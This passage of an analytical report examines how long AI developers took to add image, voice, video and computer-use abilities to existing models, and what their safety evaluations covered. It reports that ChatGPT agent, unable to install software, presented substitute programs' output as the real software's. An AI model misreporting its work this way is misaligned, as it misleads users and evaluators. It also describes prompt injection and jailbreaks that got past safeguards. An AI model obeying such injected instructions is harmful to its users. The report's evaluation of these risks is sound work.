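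The comparison somewhat favours Google, because Google released an experimental version for developers to try, while OpenAI made its version the default image generator in ChatGPT. A consumer product needs more computing capacity and has to work for people who won't read warnings. On 7 May, Google moved to a preview version with higher usage limits. Kampf (2025) reported in *Create and edit images with Gemini 2.0 in preview* that it made better pictures and that filters blocked far fewer requests.

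Competition may have led OpenAI to release image output sooner, but Google's March release probably made little difference. OpenAI could hardly have built its system and collected thousands of red-team conversations in the 13 days between the two releases, so Google's release could at most have brought forward a nearly finished product. Google's December announcement gave OpenAI about three months' warning, long enough to change its priorities, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Lambert saw "no clear signs" of why image output had taken so long.

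Live video also arrived soon after rival products. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT gets screensharing and real-time video analysis, rivaling Gemini 2* reports that Microsoft had released a preview of a similar feature a week earlier and that Google had one too. But OpenAI released its version on the sixth day of its "12 Days of OpenAI" series, so its publicity calendar explains the exact date at least as well as competition does.

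Competition can also lengthen a lag. Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024) noted that OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. If OpenAI hurried its demonstration to get ahead of Google, every lag counted from that demonstration is longer, even if no ability arrived any later.

### Deployment or research

GPT-4o's lags mostly measure how long OpenAI took to release abilities it had already shown at launch. When a developer instead trains a new part onto a finished model, the lag includes the time needed to invent and build that part. OpenAI's red teamers had used a speaking version of GPT-4o as early as March 2024, and by late June they had tested versions that could take in live video or produce images. Subscribers got live video more than five months after that, and image output almost nine months after.

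The case is weaker for images than for speech and video. OpenAI credited "aggressive post-training" for the quality of the images, and ETCentric's *OpenAI Delivers Native GPT-4o Image Generator to ChatGPT* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the improvement took a year of work. OpenAI also kept changing GPT-4o under the same name, including in an April 2025 update that it later withdrew. The March 2025 image generator was therefore probably better than the one the red teamers had used, and some of the 316 days went into improving it.

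Subscribers waited 134 days for GPT-4o's speech and 213 for its video, compared with 195 for GPT-4's image input. These few cases don't show that OpenAI was getting faster at releasing abilities its models already had.

The delay between GPT-4o's text-only release and the release of its speech feature created a problem for outside testers. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed GPT-4o after the text-only release. Their results could not cover the speech that subscribers got later that summer, even though OpenAI had already demonstrated it on stage.

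OpenAI has since given these abilities their own names, so a similar improvement today could count as a successor. OpenAI says ChatGPT's voice now runs on models called GPT-Live, and it published the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* for its image generator on 8 September 2026.

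## Image understanding added to open-weight models

Unlike GPT-4 and GPT-4o, some open-weight models could not process images when they were released, and engineers later trained them to do so. The engineers published their methods, so their work gives a rough lower limit on how long the technical part takes. Engineers outside Meta added basic image understanding to the company's first LLaMA model within 52 days of its release, and the training run took less than a day.

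### How a text model gets image input

A language model turns each token of text into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through many layers, and predicts the next token.

To add image understanding to a language model, engineers start with an image encoder, which divides a picture into small square patches and produces a vector for each one. They usually use a pretrained encoder, often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions.

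The encoder's vectors don't yet fit the language model and may even have the wrong length. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes two ways of connecting the networks. The open models LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 use a projection, a small trained network that converts each patch vector into one that resembles the vector of a word. The results go into the prompt alongside the user's text. Llama 3.2 uses cross-attention, where engineers insert new layers between the language model's existing ones so that the text vectors can take in information from the image vectors.

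A projection is small and takes little compute to train, but the image vectors then take up room in the prompt and pass through every layer of the language model. This can add a lot of computation. In Meta's training data for Llama 3, an average image came to 2,308 tokens and its text to only 192. Cross-attention avoids that extra computation but adds many more parameters (weights).

Training the combined model usually starts with captions and moves on to questions and answers. If engineers freeze the language model, it answers text-only questions exactly as before. If they let its weights change, it may learn to use images better but lose some skill with text.

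### LLaVA, an addition by outsiders

Meta released LLaMA, a text-only model, to researchers on 24 February 2023. In March, other researchers released Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for conversation. On 17 April, 52 days after LLaMA's release, *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which connects Vicuna to CLIP's image encoder. The team, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University, made the weights, training data and a demonstration public. ChatGPT's subscribers began to get image input 161 days after LLaVA was introduced.

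An earlier paper, *LLaMA-Adapter*, described image input for LLaMA in March 2023, at most 35 days after the model's release. The method kept the image encoder and LLaMA frozen and trained only a small projection network and some new attention components.

LLaVA's connection is about as simple as a connection can be. If Z is the set of vectors that CLIP produces for a picture, the vectors that go into the prompt are H = W · Z, where W is a single matrix of trainable numbers. Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages on eight A100s, a type of Nvidia chip:

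- They trained only W, on 595,000 pictures with captions, which took no more than 4 hours.
- They trained W and Vicuna together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about pictures, which took no more than 10 hours.

The total is at most 112 chip-hours. Preparing the data was the more inventive part. Few examples existed of people asking an assistant about a picture, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. GPT-4 could take only text, so they gave it captions and object coordinates for each picture and asked for conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions written as if it could see the scene.

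On a test of 90 questions about 30 pictures, LLaVA scored 85.1% with these training examples and 21.5% without them. A text-only GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10. The percentages are LLaVA's grades divided by those of another text-only GPT-4, which answered from written descriptions of the pictures, so they are not shares of correct answers. GPT-4 had also written the training examples, so the grader may have favoured LLaVA's style. On a harder set of 60 questions about 24 pictures, LLaVA scored 67.3%, compared with 38.1% for BLIP-2, an earlier model with image input.

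LLaVA also scored 90.92% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, after up to 4 hours of separate fine-tuning. The best earlier result was 91.68%. But text-only GPT-4 scored 82.69%, which means much of LLaVA's score doesn't depend on understanding images.

LLaVA sometimes made basic mistakes. Shown a fridge that held yogurt and strawberries, it answered that the fridge contained strawberry yogurt. Liu and colleagues suspected that it sometimes processed a picture as a collection of patches without relating them to each other.

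The 52 days are therefore the time it took to build a research prototype, and a company with millions of users would need something more reliable. A small team built the prototype in only weeks, starting with a trained encoder and a conversational language model and using GPT-4 to write training data.

### Llama 3.2, an addition by the developer

Meta released the first Llama 3 models on 18 April 2024 and Llama 3.1 on 23 July, all of them text-only. On 25 September, 160 days after Llama 3 and 64 days after Llama 3.1, it released two models that accept image input, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters (Meta, *Llama 3.2*, 2024). These count as additions despite their new version number because Meta documented that it had built them on Llama 3.1.

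Meta had done much of the work before those 64 days began. Its July technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), already reports test results for versions of Llama 3 with vision, which Meta considered "not yet ready for release". The paper also describes adapters for video and speech, but the models released in September accepted only images and text.

Meta added image understanding to Llama 3 by inserting a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. These new layers added about 100 billion parameters to the 405 billion in the largest version. Meta trained them on 6 billion pairs of images and text, then on about 500 million selected examples at higher resolution.

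Meta kept the language model's weights frozen throughout to guarantee that performance on text would not change, so customers could rely on earlier results for text-only prompts. Freezing the weights also allowed an unusual shortcut, in which Meta trained the image parts with the basic version of the language model, then replaced it with the version trained for chat and continued from there.

Meta kept training the encoder because this improved it, especially at reading text in pictures. Meta had also noticed that encoders trained by matching pictures with captions lose information about exactly where things are. To recover some of this information, it passed on vectors from five intermediate layers of the encoder as well as from the last layer.

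The paper compares the results with those of commercial models. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3 8B with vision | Llama 3 70B with vision | Llama 3 405B with vision | GPT-4 with vision | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 49.6 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 78.7 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 78.4 | 85.7 | 90.8 |
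| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 84.4 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 88.4 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The 70B and 405B versions beat GPT-4 with vision on all six image tests in the paper, so an adapter on a frozen language model could match a leading commercial system from the year before. But the models Meta released in September did not include the strongest version. According to *Llama Herd Expands*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the larger Llama 3.2 models were well behind Claude Sonnet 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, and behind Qwen2-VL, an open model of similar size.

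Reaching this quality took far more computation than training LLaVA. According to Meta's model card for the smaller model, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, training the two models took 2.02 million hours on H100s, a newer Nvidia chip. The 11B model alone took about 246,000 hours, more than 2,000 times LLaVA's total. If Meta had run 4,000 of these chips at once without interruption, training both models would have taken about three weeks. Collecting data, trying out designs and testing the result probably took longer.

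### Adapters compared with training on images from the start

Late fusion means attaching an encoder to a finished language model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines the alternative, native multimodal training, as training a single model from scratch on mixed text and images, so that both kinds of data share the model's capacity throughout. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) observes that most models with image input still use late fusion.

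The usual objection to late fusion is that the two networks learned separately and for different purposes. A caption may mention a cup and a plate but seldom how far apart they are. An encoder that learned from captions may discard the distance, and no adapter can restore it. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes late fusion as simpler to train but limited in how well it can combine image and text, because a frozen encoder cannot adapt to the language model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar criticism and lists Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini among the models that have moved to using images from the beginning. Meta gave up the adapter approach with Llama 4, the next generation after Llama 3.

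Results from controlled experiments are more mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters on a fixed amount of data, varying when they added images. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Mixing in images from the start preserved the model's skill with ordinary text. Adding them late gave lower loss on image captions but made the model worse at ordinary text.

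Liew and colleagues found that the late method's advantage on captions shrinks with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large has half the advantage, while the damage to text stays about the same. The lower caption loss also didn't lead to better scores on vision tests, so they recommend early mixing for large models. This is a good argument against late training that changes the language model's weights, but it applies less to Meta's approach, because freezing the weights prevents the damage to text. The largest model Liew and colleagues tested was also tiny by current standards.

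The same experiments suggest that even a good text model still needs image data. For learning to predict captions, a token of plain text was worth about 1.3% as much as a token of caption data.

Part of the weakness of late fusion may come from reusing an old encoder. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter text model and then added vision by several methods, using equal computation for each. A new encoder, trained from scratch together with the language model, did better than a ready-made one, even though the researchers did not count the computation originally used to train the ready-made one. They suggest that a new encoder can learn features that suit the language model from its first update, while a ready-made one has to unlearn some of its earlier training. If they are right, a developer can add good vision late but should expect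 to use more computation to train the encoder.

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) added image input to GLM-5.2, an open-weight text model with 743 billion parameters. They work at Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, and had no part in building GLM. They took the image encoder from another open model, Kimi K2.6, and froze both the encoder and GLM-5.2. They trained only a projection of about 50 million parameters, or 0.007% of GLM-5.2's size.

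The researchers started with Kimi's existing projection, which converted image vectors into a form that Kimi's language model could use. Many tokens appear in the vocabularies of both language models, so the researchers compared the two vectors for each shared token and calculated a rough conversion from one model's vectors to the other's. This took minutes on one chip. They then trained the projection on about 131,000 conversations about images, and on 16,384 mathematics problems turned into pictures, rewarding the system for correct answers.

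To measure what the images contributed, Lee and colleagues ran each test twice, with and without the pictures.

| Test | GLM-5.2 without images | GLM-5.2 with images |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| MMMU-Pro (a harder version) | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| BLINK (visual perception), one image | 41.7% | 50.9% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.8% | 39.6% |

The adapter clearly helped with single images but hardly helped with comparing several. The model failed to give a usable answer to 44.5% of the multi-image questions, compared with 1.7% of the same questions without images. The training data contained only single images, and the model did not learn to compare images from it.

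Some of these gaps can be filled quickly. Lee and colleagues trained the projection further on only 1,000 examples of finding the same point in two pictures, and accuracy on that task rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. For this test, they combined the two pictures into one image. Scores on the other BLINK tasks did not fall.

The choice of language model strongly affects scores, even when the adapter stays the same size. With smaller models from the Qwen3 family, scores on MMMU-Pro rose from 31.9% at 4 billion parameters to 45.3% at 14 billion. Among large models, GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 56.9%. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 62.9% with the same recipe, though under slightly different test settings. Lee and colleagues take the similar scores of GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra as a sign that a better language model no longer helps much, which seems premature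 given GLM-5.3's result. All the large models also used the same encoder, which may have limited their scores.

Outsiders can add useful image understanding to a very large model without changing its weights, and the result improves when someone releases a better text model. This evidence doesn't show how well GLM-5.2 would do if its developer had trained it on images from the start.

### Who tests an added ability

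When an outsider adds an ability to published weights, often only the outsider can test the combination before release. The developer of the text model had no image input to test, and the developer of the image encoder tested it with a different language model or none.

Liu and colleagues wrote LLaVA's main benchmarks themselves, and their published assessment of its risks is short. They warn that LLaVA can produce made-up information, which is dangerous in medicine, and that it may inherit biases from both CLIP and the language model. They added filters for harmful text and indecent pictures to their system, but the filters are separate programs, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

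LLaVA also named Elon Musk when shown a photograph of him, although he did not appear in the data used to connect the two networks. Liu and colleagues reported this as an interesting emergent behaviour. OpenAI was delaying GPT-4's image input partly to deal with that model's ability to identify people in photographs. LLaVA was released quickly partly because its developers skipped this kind of work.

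Meta had more resources for safety work and did more of it. It scanned its training images for child abuse material, removed sexual and violent pictures, blurred faces, and tested the model on human-written prompts about images. It also built a separate classifier for conversations that contain pictures, because its earlier classifiers worked only on text.

The model card for Llama 3.2 lists answering questions about documents among the intended uses. Modular, a software company, published a copy of the card's test results, with MMMU scores of 41.7% for the 11B model and 49.3% for the 90B model. These scores are well below the July figures for the 8B and 70B versions, but this doesn't mean that the models got worse, because the scores are for the models before chat training and without step-by-step reasoning.

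Meta's licence makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model suits their purpose. Its acceptable use policy withholds rights to the vision models from individuals and companies based in the European Union, though people there may use products that contain them. The 64-day lag therefore never ended for European developers under this licence, even though the weights were online.

Lee and colleagues measured ability carefully, and their tests without images show a weakness in many published scores, which is that a high score on a test like MMMU can come largely from a language model's general knowledge. GLM-5.2 got 63.6% on MMMU with no pictures, almost as much as the largest Llama 3 model scored with them in 2024, although the two teams used somewhat different sets of questions.

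However, their benchmarks are multiple-choice questions and don't measure whether GLM-5.2 still refuses a harmful request that arrives as a picture. Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that it does, because an adapter can change behaviour in unexpected ways. After the first stage of training, the adapter suppressed the language model's step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers needed a second stage to restore it reliably. They also warn against relying on safeguards trained into an adapter. The adapter's output affects a frozen language model the way instructions in a prompt do, and a user can override it with a stronger prompt.

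## Computer use in Claude and ChatGPT, 2024 to 2025

Developers also extend their models by connecting them to other software, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2023. On 23 March, nine days after GPT-4's release, it announced plugins, which let the model call other companies' services. Plus subscribers began to get plugins and web browsing on 12 May, 59 days after the release. They began to get Code Interpreter, which let the model write and run Python programs, on 6 July, 114 days after the release. OpenAI switched browsing off for almost three months that summer because browsing could display the full text of web pages in ways OpenAI had not intended. The model worked with all of these tools through text and files. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate ordinary software through the screen, and OpenAI did the same in January 2025.

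### Claude's upgrade of October 2024

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and, 124 days later, on 22 October, released an upgraded version that could operate a computer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), this ability was in public beta for developers, and six companies, including Canva and Replit, had begun to try it.

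The developer provides the computer, as Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, explained on launch day. Claude then works in a loop:

1. The developer's program takes a screenshot and sends it to Claude with the user's request.
2. Claude decides what to do next. For a click, it counts how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move.
3. Claude outputs a command, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type.
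4. The program carries out the command, takes a new screenshot and sends it back.

The loop repeats until the task is finished or Claude reaches a step limit. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to enter a company's details in a supplier form. The details were missing from the spreadsheet it had been given, so it opened a search page in another tab, found them and filled in the form.

Anthropic trained Claude to use computers on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. Its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes accurate pixel counting as critical, because a model without it struggles to give mouse commands.

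Claude was slow at using a computer and often made mistakes. It had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two screenshots. While Anthropic was recording its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording, and the footage was lost. In another demonstration, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

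### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic measured the new ability with OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in web and desktop applications. A script checks the result of each task. OSWorld can also supply a text description of the screen, but Anthropic gave Claude only screenshots.

| System | Date | Success rate | Known settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-best system at Claude's launch | October 2024 | under 8% | Screenshots only |
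| Claude Sonnet 3.5, upgraded | October 2024 | 14.9% | Screenshots only, up to 15 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, upgraded | October 2024 | 22.0% | Screenshots only, up to 50 steps, optimised prompt |
| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | 38.1% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.5% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 75% | |
| Humans | | 72.36% | |

Claude's two scores come from the same weights. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the October release reports that more steps and a better prompt raised the success rate by seven percentage points. Anthropic changed both at once, so the effect of each is unknown. Success on office tasks rose from 7.7% to 17.9%, but success on operating-system tasks fell from 54.2% to 41.7%. That fall is only about three tasks out of 24, so it may be due to chance.

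Operator, OpenAI's first product that used a screen, launched 93 days after Claude's upgrade. Harshit (2025) reported its OSWorld score at launch in *Test Scores of ChatGPT’s All-new Computer-Using Agent “Operator” Might Blow Your Minds*. The step limit alone can change a score considerably, so the gap between Operator's and Claude's scores does not show exactly how much better Operator was.

The 2026 scores are second-hand. The website VibeCodeHQ reported Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, and Greyling's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Computer Use Agent* reported GPT-5.4's. If the scores are right, models reached the human success rate on OSWorld about 16 months after Claude's first attempt. Both models are successors to earlier ones, so most of this progress came from new models rather than additions to old ones. OSWorld's developers corrected the benchmark in July 2025, so the earlier and later scores may not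 cover identical tasks.

A model with a human-level score may still be worse than people at using a screen. A reader commenting on *OSWorld*, Epoch AI's critique of the benchmark, pointed out that the score may hide weaknesses in screen use if a model can solve some tasks with scripts.

Scores are also not comparable if one benchmark counts only completed tasks (binary scoring) and another gives credit for each completed stage (partial scoring). An agent that completes eight of the ten stages of every task scores 0% with binary scoring and 80% with partial scoring. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a real example from a simulated attack on an online shop's network. Given hints, the models reliably found the login page and the password, but none completed the attack. The OSWorld figures above are success rates, so partial scores from other benchmarks should not be added to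 the same trend.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic published its addendum on the day of the release. Its staff had identified four ways to abuse computer use: creating accounts in bulk, spreading content in bulk, getting around age checks and submitting abusive forms. They judged none of these risks imminent. Anthropic also built classifiers to detect when someone was using the ability and whether it was causing harm. Because a US election was two weeks away, it added systems that steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

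Anthropic also assessed whether computer use changed the model's rating under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, and kept it at AI Safety Level 2, which required no new safeguards. For biological and similar weapons, it reasoned that computer use adds little if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. For cyberattacks, it accepted that novices might find it easier to run attack programs, but thought that people who needed this help would lack the skill to be an extreme threat. It also considered computer use unnecessary for the software engineering that might make a model dangerously autonomous.

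These arguments were plausible for a system that failed at most ordinary office tasks. They get weaker as reliability improves, and Anthropic said it would revisit them. It also argued that it was better to introduce computer use first in a low-risk model than in a dangerous one. This is a good reason to release an ability early, provided the company repeats the assessment.

The biggest gap in the addendum concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Computer use makes these attacks more dangerous because the model can act on the instructions. Anthropic said the new version resisted them better, but published no success rates. It advised developers to run Claude on a separate virtual machine with limited access to data and the internet, and to have a person supervise sensitive tasks. Its current documentation,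 *Computer use tool*, still warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions it finds on web pages or in images.

The addendum shows that the upgrade also changed how often the model refused requests. The new version correctly refused 89.2% of a set of toxic requests, compared with 96.4% for the June version, and wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless ones, compared with 11.0%. A customer who had tested the June version's refusals would have had to test the new version too, even though the model's name was the same.

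### The joint government evaluation

The US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested the upgraded model before its release and gave Anthropic their findings. They published the findings on 19 November 2024, 28 days after the release. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel tests of a model before release.

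*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports the main results of tests by US AISI and UK AISI. The institutes tested the model in four areas and compared it with the June version, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview.

| Test | Upgraded Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% |
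| Improving machine-learning models (US; 100% is the best human improvement) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

The cybersecurity results differ by only one solved challenge in each test, with 13 compared with 14 in the US test and 5 compared with 4, out of 14, in the UK test. In both tests, the model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once.

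In biology, where only the US institute published results, the model scored well below human experts on most sets of questions. It was about level with them on reading tables, and slightly ahead on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could run Python programs. Both institutes found that known jailbreaks could get around its safeguards in most cases.

The institutes did not test computer use, which was the new ability. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) lists the tools they gave the model: a command line, Python, file editing, a program for analysing software and a way to submit answers. None of these lets a model see or click on a screen. The US institute suggested that adding tools with graphical interfaces would probably improve the biology results. The evaluation is therefore weak evidence about what Claude could do with a mouse and keyboard, though it is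 good evidence about the new weights.

Companies choose whether to allow pre-release testing. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The report relies on unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator as a research preview on 23 January 2025, 255 days after GPT-4o. Operator used a browser in the same kind of loop as Claude. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it as combining GPT-4o's image understanding with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. OpenAI also trained the model specifically on buttons, menus and text fields.

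On 17 July 2025, 175 days after Operator, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. It combined Operator's browser with deep research, an existing ChatGPT tool that searches many web pages and writes a report. It also had a text-only browser, a terminal for running programs and connections to services such as Google Drive. The tools shared one virtual computer, so the model could download a file in the browser, edit it in the terminal and check the result on screen. Pro, Plus and Team subscribers got it first, and Enterprise and Edu customers got it 22 days later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

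ChatGPT agent ran on a new model from the same family as o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI gave the new model no public name other than ChatGPT agent, so the release is better described as adding an ability to ChatGPT than to o3.

OpenAI reported clear gains on tasks that need the tools. According to The Decoder, the agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information online, and beat deep research by 17.4 percentage points. The agent scored 45.5% on a spreadsheet test, compared with 20% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel.

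### Why OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" capability in biology as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. This was the first release it had treated this way, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together cross it.

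Its test results were mixed:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model, but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.
- On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, it scored above 63%, the level of the 80th-percentile expert, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%.

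SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. It found the agent roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining several sources, a skill it considered particularly useful to a malicious actor. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of this kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. But when the agent could not install some protein-design software, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as if it came from the real software.

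SecureBio also had trouble testing a system that was still changing. During two of its tests, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. The agent's scores fell below o3's, so they probably understate what the finished product could do.

OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two 60-minute quizzes about producing biological agents, one with ordinary web search alone and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. Average scores were 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it on one topic, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other. The study was only large enough to detect a large effect and found none, so a small benefit remains possible. Participants used a version with safeguards, so the result reflects the protected system more than what the model could do without them.

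The precaution seems justified. Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss a gradual rise. The agent also improved at combining sources, which matters for a novice who has to piece together a method. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also praised the decision to act without definitive proof. OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5's reasoning model three weeks later.

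OpenAI did not treat the agent as High in cybersecurity, where it performed about as well as o3. OpenAI also found no improvement on software engineering and AI research tasks.

### Safeguards and their tests

OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with biological weapons and to avoid giving detailed instructions for research that could be misused. It also added two automatic checks on all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether the content is safe to show. On difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. OpenAI also reviews conversations, bans accounts and pays selected researchers to find universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many questions.

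Outside testers found weaknesses in the agent before release. The UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. However, it judged the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a similar way. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security measures that its framework requires at the High level.

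The agent could also read private email and act on websites, so OpenAI tested its resistance to prompt injection and its caution with risky actions. These results are for the model without the surrounding filters.

| Desired behaviour | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 | Operator with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on screen | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
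| Resists fetching and leaking private data | 67% | 75% | 58% |
| Asks before taking a relevant action | 91.0% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 98% | 92% |

The agent was worse than the o3 version of Operator on four of the five measures, and it had more tools and so more ways to do damage. OpenAI compensated by turning off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, allowing the terminal to download only certain kinds of data, and pausing the agent on sensitive sites when the user stopped watching.

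### How much came from tools and how much from training

Both models needed a program to carry out commands such as clicks, but both companies also trained new weights. To separate the effect of the program from the effect of the training, a developer would have to run the same tests on the old weights with the new tools. Anthropic published no OSWorld score for the June version of Claude, so this comparison is missing for computer use.

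The details Anthropic published suggest that training mattered a great deal. The model had to learn to count pixels before it could use a mouse well. The upgrade also improved work that involves no screen, raising the share of real software problems Claude solved on a standard coding test from 33.4% to 49.0%. Both versions have a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, which is consistent with further training of an existing model but doesn't prove it.

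For ChatGPT agent, the evidence points more towards the tools. When OpenAI tested the agent and o3 on cybersecurity challenges with the same command-line tools and no browsing, the two performed about equally. On a set of short factual questions, o3 with browsing scored 95.4% and the agent 91.4%, though OpenAI thought errors in its answer key explained some of the difference. The agent did better mainly on tasks that required long searches.

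However, some of that advantage may come from training the model to use the tools well. Deep research could already browse the web, but the agent still beat it by 17.4 percentage points on BrowseComp. OpenAI did not publish a test of o3 with the agent's full set of tools, so it is unclear whether the extra tools, the new training or both explain the gap.

The US institute tested the upgraded Claude on the same biology questions with and without Python, keeping the model's weights fixed. Python clearly improved its answers about DNA and protein sequences but had no clear effect on its answers about cloning DNA, so the value of a tool depends heavily on the task.

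## Additions to GPT-6 in its first months, autumn 2026

GPT-6 Astra, the first model in the GPT-6 family, could already accept images, search the web and operate a computer when OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, whereas OpenAI had released GPT-4 and GPT-4o with most of their non-text abilities switched off. Over the next three months, OpenAI mostly added abilities that let ChatGPT work for longer with less supervision.

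The first users were a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI promised subscribers access within days but did not record the date they received it in its ChatGPT release notes. On 9 September it announced that ChatGPT's voice mode could use Astra for harder questions, so subscribers probably had the model by then. If the first organisations count as hand-picked partners, the lags below are up to six days too long.

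| Date | Change | Kind of change | Days since 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two more models in the family | New model | 19 |
| 29 September | Dots, agents that keep working between conversations | New ability | 26 |
| 6 October | Audio uploads | New ability | 33 |
| 7 October | GPT-6 in the Chat tab, with answers that begin while the model still works | New model | 34 |
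| 16 October | Parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro | New ability | 43 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | New model | 53 |
| 13 November | ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for purchases | Tool connection | 71 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | New model | 75 |
| 2 December | Dots for Plus subscribers, and for Pro subscribers in more of Europe | Wider access | 90 |

The November and December dates come from *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's notes hosted on Releasebot, a website that collects software updates.

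### Three new abilities in 71 entries

OpenAI published 71 entries in the ChatGPT release notes from 3 September to 2 December, including 16 on 29 September. The table counts each entry once, by its main change.

| Kind of change | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New ability | 3 | Audio uploads |
| New tool connection | 16 | iCloud Mail and Calendar |
| Successor or other new model | 10 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
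| Wider access | 7 | Finances, a personal money tool, for free users |
| Interface, settings and sharing | 27 | Chats locked with a PIN |
| Billing and usage limits | 8 | Gift cards |

Only about 4% of the entries in the release notes add an ability, so the length of the notes is a poor measure of how quickly the system gains abilities.

Three entries were hard to classify:

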